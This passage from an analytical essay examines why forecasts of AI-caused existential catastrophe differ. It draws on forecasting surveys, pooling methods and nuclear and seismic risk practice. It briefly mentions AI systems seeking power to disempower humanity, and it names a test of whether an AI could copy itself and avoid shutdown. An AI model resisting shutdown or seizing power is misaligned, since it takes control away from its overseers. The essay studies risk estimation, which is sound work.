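so an estimate that assumes advanced AI is always at least as high as one that doesn't. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate for 2070, which Hadshar quotes, shows how this works. Carlsmith gave 65 percent to the event that AI systems with advanced planning abilities become possible and affordable, and 80 percent to strong incentives to build and deploy them. He gave 40 percent to its being much harder to build safe ones than superficially attractive ones that seek power. Finally, he gave 65 percent to some of them seeking power in ways that do, say, more than a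 trillion dollars of damage. Each figure assumes the steps before it. Multiplied together they give about 14 percent. Somebody who takes the first step for granted gets 21 percent from the same beliefs, and somebody who takes the first two for granted gets 26.

After the XPT, the institute asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The gap between the groups shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold, which suggests that they didn't disagree mainly about whether such AI was coming.

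### Question wording

People can also give very different answers to questions that are logically the same. Alongside the XPT, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 from all causes and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up with the same sample, the institute first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". Both medians fell by a factor of more than half a million, to 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

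In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain estimate to stay near whatever number a person has just seen or thought of. "One in X" brings lotteries to mind, which lowers estimates, and the examples of rare events lower them too. But percentages may raise estimates, because people seldom use them for anything below one percent. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

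It also doesn't show that the lower answers are better. The public's lower median, one in 15 million for extinction from all causes, is about 650 times lower than the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from natural causes alone. At least one of the public's two medians must be wrong by orders of magnitude, and perhaps both are.

Experts with settled views and superforecasters who work with probabilities all the time would presumably change their answers less. But even if their answers shifted a thousand times less than the public's did, they would still change by a factor of several hundred, so the same experiment would be worth running on them. Until somebody does, part of the spread between surveys could come from how the organisers asked the question.

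Misreading a question can have similar effects. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* because of an error over a question framed as a prediction of other people's judgement. A panellist's forecast of what will happen is a different quantity from their guess about what others will think, even when both are percentages.

### What discussion could not resolve

If differences in definitions, horizons and wording explained the whole spread, people who settled on one question and discussed it would reach similar answers. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account.

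The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the XPT. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI, whom the organisers expected to give a probability above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. The organisers chose the two groups for their disagreement, so the study can show why such people disagree but not how far apart experts are in general.

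All the participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below a trillion dollars a year. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and held about 35 moderated video calls in pairs, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also questioned outside specialists on AI risk.

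| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% | 250 |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% | 170 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The discussion explains little of the change between the first two rows. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. The disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

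The third row shows that part of the original gap came from disagreement about whether anyone would survive. Many sceptics thought AI could kill most people but would struggle to reach those in remote places, or would have no reason to try. When the outcome is the death of 60 percent of humanity rather than extinction or permanent collapse, the gap shrinks by about a third on a logarithmic scale, to a 32-fold difference.

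Both sides thought powerful AI would probably arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically important kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of a bad outcome within a thousand years were therefore close.

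Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main points of disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society will respond. Moderate differences on several such points can produce an enormous one overall. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe requires all four to go badly. A concerned forecaster gives each a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it, and a sceptic gives each 17.5 percent. The results are

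0.7⁴ ≈ 24 percent, and 0.175⁴ ≈ 0.09 percent

which is almost exactly the gap at the start of the project, although the two never differ by more than a factor of four on any single point. titotal makes a related observation: multiplying many uncertain numbers tends to give results spread over orders of magnitude. The same arithmetic was at work in the Reactor Safety Study.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics said demonstrations of this kind would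 move them more than theoretical arguments had. Judging by the participants' own expectations, most of the disagreement will remain after 2030.

The remaining disagreement seems to be about where to start. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Both starting points are reasonable, and no fact about AI in the next few years will settle which one applies.

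The spread may also come partly from forecasters' psychology. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion in the XPT hardly changed either side's estimates. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of embarrassment, as with forecasts for 2100. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore reflect differences in how inclined people are to expect disaster in general.

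### How uncertain each forecaster is

Nearly all these figures are point estimates, so the spread between them is a poor measure of how uncertain each forecaster is. A person who answers 3 percent may be quite sure of that number, or may think 0.1 or 30 percent almost as reasonable.

Some of the surveys report ranges, but these show how precisely the survey measured a group's typical answer, not how uncertain its members were about the future. In the XPT, the 95 percent intervals for human extinction from all causes had upper ends only two to five times their lower ends. These were intervals for each group's median, so with ten times as many participants they would shrink to about a third of their width, even though nobody would know any more about the future. Similarly, the interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent that Saeri and colleagues give for dangerous capabilities is for their panel's average.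 Their experts did spread points over five levels of harm, but each expert still gave a single number for "catastrophic".

The cruxes come closer to showing how far an estimate would move with more evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with two participants. The concerned one, at 25 percent, would move to about 6 percent if the event happened and to 30 percent if it didn't. The sceptic, at 1 percent, would move to 3.4 or 0.4 percent. As with tank 1, the two ranges don't overlap. But each range reflects the answer to only one question, and neither person claims that a true value lies inside it.

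Nobody can yet repeat Amendola's test for overconfidence on AI forecasters, because most of them have not given a range around their own estimate. The surveys do show how much the forecasters' estimates differ from one another.

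## The case for widening each estimate's range

The most direct lesson of the engineering record is that anyone who estimates the probability of a catastrophe should give a range wider than their own analysis suggests. A range calculated within a model, like the Reactor Safety Study's factor of five, leaves out the chance that the model itself is wrong. Analysts of rare events seldom learn that a model was wrong, so they have little experience for judging how often that happens.

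### The chance that the argument is wrong

Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute put this argument into a formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report's estimate is only the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The report gives P(X|A), the probability of X given A, but a decision-maker needs P(X):

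P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that even if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so if the report had said one in a trillion, the reader's answer would still be about one in a million.

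The chance of a flaw in a risk assessment may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical publishing, which suggests that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on getting them right. These are loose analogies, since nobody has counted the errors in risk assessments.

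An estimate can be wrong because of a flaw in the calculation, the model or the theory behind it. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody at the time knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. More care with the inputs would therefore not have made his range wide enough to include the true age, which is more than a hundred times its upper limit.

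Ord and colleagues apply the idea to particle accelerators. Some people feared that an accelerator at Brookhaven could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists calculated an upper limit on the risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times that limit.

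The argument turned out to be flawed because it relied on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, and nobody would be around to notice if they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the accelerator had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, they found a risk below 10⁻¹² per year, a stricter limit than the flawed argument had given. An unsound argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, and the formula's result depends heavily on P(X|not A), the number people know least about.

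Ord and colleagues admit this difficulty. For the Large Hadron Collider, the larger accelerator near Geneva, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. A disaster would kill everybody, about 6.5 billion people at the time, so the second term of the formula has to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A), the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, would have to be below 0.15 percent. They say that nobody had given a good reason to think it so low, though they don't claim that it is higher.

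Extremely small estimates are the most vulnerable to this argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made by the collider would cause a disaster. If the reasoning behind that figure had a one in a million chance of being wrong, and disaster had a one in a million chance in that case, the risk would be 10⁻¹², which is still tiny but 10²⁸ times larger than Mangano's figure.

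Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty tends to raise an estimate that is close to zero, because almost any alternative is higher. This is their reply to the objection that uncertainty could just as well lower a probability, and they accept that the same reasoning lowers an estimate close to 100 percent. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should take the one-in-a-billion report at face value, and a 10 percent chance that the risk is one in a million, the combined estimate is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

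### What a wider range does to the mean

Widening a range can also raise a probability without any change to the analyst's central figure. Engineers often describe an uncertain failure frequency with a log-normal distribution, the bell curve on a logarithmic scale that Rasmussen's team used for the control rods. Its median is the value that the true frequency is equally likely to be above or below. If s is the standard deviation of the frequency's natural logarithm, then

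mean = median × exp(s²/2)

The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. If it is k times the median, s is therefore ln(k)/1.645. Take a median of one in a million per year:

| 95th percentile | s | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the median | 1.40 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 times the median | 2.80 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The median is the same in both rows, but the second mean is almost 20 times the first. The high and low values balance on a logarithmic scale, but the high ones raise the mean more than the low ones reduce it. A frequency 100 times the median is 99 millionths above it, while a frequency one-hundredth of the median is less than one millionth below it. In the wider distribution, the mean is higher than 92 percent of the possible values. It depends mostly on the far upper tail, where analysts have the least evidence.

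So an engineer who reports too narrow a range around the median will also report too low a mean. The effect grows quickly with the width of the range. Doubling s raises the ratio of mean to median to its fourth power, in this case from 2.7 to 50.

### The Livermore and EPRI earthquake studies

Two studies of American nuclear plants show how much this can matter. The US Geological Survey had warned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that an earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, might happen elsewhere on the eastern seaboard. In the 1980s the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) each estimated how often strong shaking would hit the plants east of the Rocky Mountains. They ranked the sites in about the same order, but Livermore's mean frequencies were consistently higher, often by a large factor.

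The engineer Allin Cornell compared the studies in 1992. He found that their medians for a given site were broadly similar, but that Livermore's wider ranges made its means significantly higher, according to *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026). For studies with doubtful ranges, Cornell suggested keeping the median and multiplying it by the ratio of mean to median from studies whose uncertainty is better established.

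The medians did not always agree so well. A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, showed the results for three widely separated sites, and Livermore's median was well above EPRI's at two of them. The panel reported that Livermore's researchers eventually traced the gap to how the experts had been questioned, and that accounting for this shrank it from orders of magnitude to small factors. According to Sobel (1994), in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, Livermore went back to its experts to improve their estimates of uncertainty, then updated its results.

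The comparison therefore supports the arithmetic better than it supports the advice to widen. Width did drive the means apart, but the laboratory that produced the study with the wider ranges revised it. A range can also be too wide. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas note that larger uncertainties generally lead engineers to design for stronger shaking, which costs more.

A survey by Aldama-Bustos and Douglas of 30 earthquake assessments, nearly all for nuclear sites, gives some support to people who suspect that ranges are still too narrow. The uncertainty was about the same for shaking that occurs once in 475 years as for shaking that occurs once in 100,000 years, although analysts have far less data on the rarer kind. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas had expected the uncertainty to vary with the rarity of the shaking. Perhaps the main uncertainties are the same for both, or perhaps analysts don't widen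 their ranges enough when they go beyond the data.

### Widening an estimate of AI catastrophe

A few estimates of AI catastrophe are as low as those Ord and colleagues criticise. The median superforecaster in the XPT put extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. Someone who agrees with that figure, but allows a 5 percent chance that their reasoning is unsound and a 1 percent risk of extinction if it is, should raise their estimate to about one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher.

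Most estimates are much higher to begin with. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the debate about AI with the decision to launch Challenger, notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The formula can raise or lower an estimate of 10 percent. Suppose a forecaster thinks her argument has a 30 percent chance of being unsound. The first term is then 7 percent. If she would put the risk at 1 percent without the argument, the total is 7.3 percent, but if she would put it at 50 percent, the total is 22 percent. Ord and colleagues say that model error hardly matters for moderately high estimates, but they have in mind scientific arguments that are very unlikely to be wrong. Arguments about future AI are much less secure, so the correction can be large, and its direction depends on what the forecaster would believe if the argument failed.

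The log-normal calculation also needs a change, because with a median of 10 percent and a 95th percentile ten times higher, one in twenty of the possible probabilities would exceed 100 percent. Using a bell curve on the logarithm of the odds instead keeps every probability between zero and 100 percent. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99. The table shows the mean for several medians when the odds at each end of the 90 percent range differ from the median odds by a factor of ten or a hundred.

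| Median | Mean, factor of 10 | Mean, factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | about 50 in a million |
| 1% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 16% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 84% | 75% |
| 99% | 97.6% | 91.7% |

Widening an estimate's range moves its mean towards 50 percent. Engineers nearly always work with the small probabilities near the top of this table, so for them overconfidence is a reason to raise the estimate. AI forecasters' estimates are spread across the whole table. If Yampolskiy is overconfident in the same way as Rasmussen's team, the correction lowers his estimate, because it is above 50 percent.

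Wider ranges would still leave the two sides of the AI debate far apart. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 0.12 percent chance of existential catastrophe and the median concerned participant gave 20 percent. If each figure is the median of one person's range, and that range extends by a factor of 100 in the odds, the means are about 2.2 and 34 percent. The concerned participant's estimate is then about 15 times the sceptic's, down from about 170 times, but the gap between them grows from 20 to more than 30 percentage points.

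All of this assumes that the forecaster's number is a median. If she says 1 percent because she would accept a bet at those odds, then 1 percent is already the mean of her range, and stating the range doesn't change it. The same was true of the earlier forecaster whose 10 percent could be "anywhere from 1 to 19". An engineer who calculates a median frequency from a fault tree has a reason to convert it to a mean, but a forecaster who judges an event's likelihood directly may already have given a mean, and readers can't tell from "1 percent" alone whether she has.

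### "Dissolving" the risk

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, made an ambitious attempt to put ranges into an estimate of AI risk. Bates entered the paper in a competition in which the Future Fund, a grant-making foundation, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views. The fund estimated a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if somebody builds artificial general intelligence.

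Bates adapted Carlsmith's chain of steps and asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate a probability at each of six steps. On average, they gave 97 percent to strong incentives to build such systems, but 57 percent to a misbehaving AI gaining enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7 percent.

Bates then used the disagreement at each step to measure that step's uncertainty. A computer picked one person's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3 percent, and about one in twenty were 50 percent or more. Bates summarised the results by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gave a probability of 1.6 percent.

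The results are often low because one low probability makes the whole product low, however high the others are. Four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent give about 1.3 percent, and adding a sixth at 100 percent doesn't change that. Bates concluded that people who multiply their best guesses overlook this and so overestimate the risk.

Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who worked at the foundation behind the competition but not on the prizes, objected that the headline figure used the wrong average. The simple mean of the same results is 9.65 percent. Rheingans-Yoo illustrates the difference with a game that a player wins by getting heads on two coins. The first coin is fair, and the second comes up heads either 2 or 98 percent of the time, which the player considers equally likely. The chance of winning is either 1 or 49 percent. A bet that pays 80 dollars for a win and costs 20 for a loss is worth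 taking if that chance is above 20 percent. The simple mean is 25 percent, so the player should accept and would gain five dollars per game on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives less than 10 percent, so a player who relied on it would turn down a good bet.

Rheingans-Yoo is right about this, at least if the 5,000 results represent one person's uncertainty about the risk. The simulation picks the answers for each step independently, so the simple mean of its results must be close to the product of the steps' simple means. Spreading the answers out around the same simple means would not change that overall mean. The naive figure of 18.7 percent was higher only because Bates had also used the odds to average the answers at each step. The fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent therefore comes from the choice of averages, mostly from the choice of the last average.

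The independent draws matter too, because, as Bates admits, the method is very sensitive to correlation between the steps. If one person gives 90 percent to all six steps and another gives 30 percent to all six, their totals are 53 and 0.07 percent, with a simple mean of 27 percent. If a computer instead picks each step's answer at random from the two people, the mean falls to 4.7 percent, because most of the resulting sets combine high answers on some steps with low answers on others. In a later check, Bates kept each respondent's six answers together. The simple mean was then about 17 percent and the geometric mean 2.3 percent, so the choice of average still made much more difference than the mixing.

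The direction of the result also depends on how the chain is built. Bates assumed that a catastrophe requires all six steps to go badly. If survival instead required six things to go well, and people gave those steps the same probabilities, the same method would produce a 1.6 percent chance of survival. Bates tested a four-step version, and the geometric mean hardly changed, but that version still assumed that a catastrophe requires every step to go badly.

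Bates argued more broadly that the distribution matters more than any average of it. If the risk is either very low or very high, and research could establish which, that research is valuable because the two cases call for different policies. Rheingans-Yoo agrees that distributions can be useful but points out that a 10 percent risk can be split up in many ways, such as an even chance of 1 or 19 percent, or a 10 percent chance of 99.1 percent and a 90 percent chance of 0.1 percent. To be useful, a distribution has to come with an explanation of what differs between the low-risk and high-risk cases, and whether anybody can influence it. The survey can't provide that explanation, because each respondent gave a single number per step.

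### How much to widen

Some rules widen a stated range by a factor based on how often past results fell outside their stated ranges, but estimating that factor requires many cases with both a stated range and a known outcome. AI catastrophe has no such cases, because forecasters seldom state ranges and no outcome would show what the probability had been.

Short-range AI forecasts can be checked against outcomes, and some have been badly wrong, such as the XPT superforecasters' date for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. But a ten-year error in a date can't be converted into an error factor for the odds of extinction. Cornell's correction makes up for the lack of known outcomes by borrowing ranges from better studies of the same kind of hazard, but no analysis of AI risk yet has a range that other researchers trust enough to borrow.

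The amount of widening is therefore a matter of judgement. A forecaster with a median of 1 percent can defend a mean of 2.4 or 8.3 percent, depending on whether she thinks a factor of ten or a hundred is more realistic. She can at least open that judgement to criticism by stating, as Ord and colleagues ask, the chance that her argument is unsound and the probability of catastrophe she would give if it were.

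## The case for weighting the disagreement between experts

A forecaster who suspects that her argument is unsound can compare her estimate with those of other competent people. Some of them may have used a model she rejected or counted a cause she overlooked. The gap between their estimates and hers is then evidence about errors that her own uncertainty range leaves out.

### What the spread adds to a single analysis

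For tank 1 in the earlier example, three teams gave narrow ranges around estimates that were a factor of ten apart. A regulator who hired only Team B would see one narrow range. A regulator who hired all three and trusted them equally could combine their distributions into one, for which

total variance = average variance within the analyses + variance between their estimates

The variance is about 0.03 within each analysis and about 0.67 between the estimates, measured in orders of magnitude. About 95 percent of the total variance comes from the disagreement between the teams, which appears in none of the three reports. For tank 2, more than 99 percent of the variance comes from the teams' own ranges. Unlike the distance between the highest and lowest estimates, the variance doesn't keep growing as more teams take part.

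Ignoring the disagreement means giving one analyst all the weight and the others none. That is hard to justify when the analysts are equally qualified, as the ASSURANCE teams were. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at TU Delft, points out that people consult experts when a decision involves substantial scientific uncertainty, so the experts will typically disagree. Cooke (2007) proposes treating their judgements as scientific data. Reporting only a consensus discards some of these data. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than official risk assessments suggest.

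Combining opinions may also bring the answer closer to the truth. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, cite the Condorcet jury theorem, which applies when people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. Rowe and Beard warn that experts often share biases, and that pressure to conform can strengthen them. The theorem also applies only if each expert has some real evidence about the answer, and it is uncertain whether experts have such evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened.

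### Linear and logarithmic pools

Suppose five people estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, with the same definition and the same end date, and answer 0.01, 0.4, 3, 25 and 95 percent. The linear pool is the ordinary average of these probabilities. The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds:

(0.0001 × 0.0040 × 0.031 × 0.33 × 19)^(1/5) ≈ 0.038

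Odds of 0.038 to 1 correspond to a probability of 3.7 percent. The table compares the two pools with the median and shows what happens when one person drops out.

| | Linear pool | Median | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 24.7% | 3% | 3.7% |
| Without the 95% estimate | 7.1% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Without the 0.01% estimate | 30.9% | 14% | 14.3% |

The linear pool depends mostly on the high estimates. The 95 percent estimate contributes more than three quarters of the total, and the three lowest estimates together contribute less than 3 percent. If the most sceptical person lowered their estimate from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the pool would barely change.

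The same change would cut the logarithmic pool from 3.7 to 1.5 percent, because the two answers are two orders of magnitude apart, which is a large gap on a logarithmic scale. A single answer of exactly zero makes the logarithmic pool zero, whatever the other answers are, so anyone who pools the XPT results this way must exclude the seven zeros or replace them with some small number.

The better rule depends on why the five people disagree. If a reader thinks one of them has the right model but has no idea which, she should give each a one in five chance of being right, and the linear pool is then her probability of a catastrophe. But the five may instead have the same evidence and make random errors in judging it. If those errors are about as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten, averaging the logarithms of the odds tends to cancel them. AI forecasters probably disagree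 for both reasons, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

Each rule can also give inconsistent answers. Suppose two experts both put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent. One splits it into 1 percent from misuse and 9 percent from loss of control, and the other reverses the split. The linear pool gives 5 percent for each cause, which adds up to 10. The logarithmic pool gives 3.1 percent for each, or 6.1 percent in total, although both experts said 10.

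The linear pool gives different answers depending on whether updating on new evidence comes before or after averaging. An experimental result that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't should lead everyone to multiply their odds by ten. If the five people update first, their estimates average 41 percent, but a reader who averages their old estimates and then updates gets 77 percent. The two figures match only if she also gives more weight to the people who had most expected such a result. The logarithmic pool gives 27.5 percent in either order.

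Clemen and Winkler (1999) discuss various methods of combining experts' estimates for risk analysis and treat the choice of method as part of designing the process. The choice hardly matters when the estimates are close together. For example, the linear pool of 2, 3 and 4 percent is 3.0 percent, and the logarithmic pool is 2.9 percent. It matters for AI because the estimates are far apart.

### Cooke's performance weights

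All the pools so far count every expert equally. Around 1990 Cooke developed a method, often called the classical model, that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert states the three values that they think the answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below.

If an expert is perfectly calibrated, on average 5 percent of the correct answers will fall below her ranges, 45 percent in the lower part, 45 percent in the upper part and 5 percent above. An expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose an expert gives ranges for ten questions, and no correct answers fall below her ranges, five fall in the lower part, four in the upper part and one above. Her score is about 0.68. If another expert's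 counts are three, three, two and two, half of his ranges miss the correct answer, and his score is about 0.014.

The method multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't get a large weight just by giving very wide ranges. If the two experts' ranges are equally informative, the first gets 98 percent of the weight. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) explains that the organisers can also exclude anyone whose performance falls below a threshold.

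Cooke's method penalises experts for giving ranges that are too narrow, as the engineers did, and its record looks good. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke and Louis Goossens compared the method with equal weights in 45 studies and found that the method scored higher in 44. But they calculated those scores on the same questions that had set the weights, which gave the method an advantage. Rowe and Beard cite later work by Abigail Colson and Cooke as showing that the method clearly outperforms a simple mean or median.

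The weights can also be unreliable, because most panels answer few test questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a critique by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who consider ten questions too few to show whether an expert is calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Related questions reduce reliability further, because one surprise can make several answers wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

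### The seismic engineers' procedure

Earthquake engineers needed a way to handle expert disagreement after the Livermore and EPRI studies gave such different results for the same nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Its seven members included Robert Budnitz, who had co-written the Lewis report, and Allin Cornell. In 1997 the Commission published the committee's guidelines as *Recommendations for probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*.

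The committee concluded that studies usually differed more because of how the organisers had used their experts than because of the science. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), which summarises the guidelines, lists what had gone wrong: experts had too little contact with one another, sponsors fixed the rule for combining answers in advance, and the same people had to defend their own theories and judge everybody else's.

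The guidelines separate these roles. A proponent argues for a particular model. A resource expert presents data without taking sides. An evaluator questions both and must judge every model impartially, including any of their own. The evaluators then build a logic tree, a diagram whose branches are the alternative models and values, each with a weight and a written justification.

Studies are carried out at one of four levels. At level 1 a small team works mainly from the literature, and at level 2 it also contacts proponents and resource experts. Level 3 adds formal workshops, where proponents debate their models in front of the evaluators and the evaluators later defend their own draft to a panel of reviewers. At level 4 several experts or teams make separate evaluations, and a facilitator combines them. Cost rises most between levels 2 and 3.

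Budnitz and colleagues wanted the experts to agree only that a combined distribution fairly represented the views of the whole informed scientific community, which they had found much easier to achieve than agreement about earthquakes. This goal affects how much weight an outlier gets. In one earlier study, an expert had been certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give that view a fifth of the total. But if the panel, including the outlier, thinks that only one in a hundred specialists would agree, the facilitator can give it a weight of one in a hundred.

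A National Research Council panel that reviewed the guidelines wrote in the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions* that it was not sure experts could assess the view of the whole informed community. In the XPT, the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, which gives some grounds for that doubt. The panel also thought that combining opinions by judgement might be at least as valid as using a formula.

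The current version, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), changes the aim to capturing "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it and its limits. Evaluators must leave out a model they consider indefensible, rather than include it with a tiny weight to seem open-minded. Reviewers check whether the evaluators have justified their weights, but do not have to agree with those weights.

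To prevent anchoring, the 2018 guidelines also recommend that organisers present early results as ratios to a reference case, so that evaluators can see which assumptions matter without steering their model towards an expected hazard. AI forecasters have no such protection, because the best-known estimates are public and many forecasters will have seen them before making their own.

Surveys of AI risk usually report the median or average of individual answers, which in effect gives every answer equal weight. In an AI version of the SSHAC procedure, people like Yudkowsky and LeCun would argue as proponents before evaluators who were committed to neither side. Participants in the adversarial collaboration already used one of the committee's techniques when they summarised an opponent's view. The estimates hardly changed, but under SSHAC they wouldn't have needed to, because the evaluators would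 only have had to agree on a fair distribution of the defensible views.

### Thirty hazard studies compared

The 2018 guidelines acknowledge that no quantitative test can show whether a SSHAC study has captured the right range. Researchers can at least check whether the procedure changes how much uncertainty a study reports, as Aldama-Bustos and Douglas did in their 2026 survey of thirty earthquake assessments. Sixteen of the assessments did not follow the SSHAC guidelines, one was at level 1, three at level 2, seven at level 3 and three at level 4.

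They fitted a log-normal distribution to each study's results for how strong shaking of a given rarity would be, and compared the standard deviations. Most were between 0.3 and 0.6, so the 90 percent range extended by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 above and below the median. The level of the procedure had little effect. Level 3 studies reported slightly more uncertainty on average than studies outside the guidelines, and their standard deviations varied less. Outside the guidelines, the standard deviations ranged from about 0.1 for a study of a Slovenian plant to about 1.2 for Livermore's study of the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

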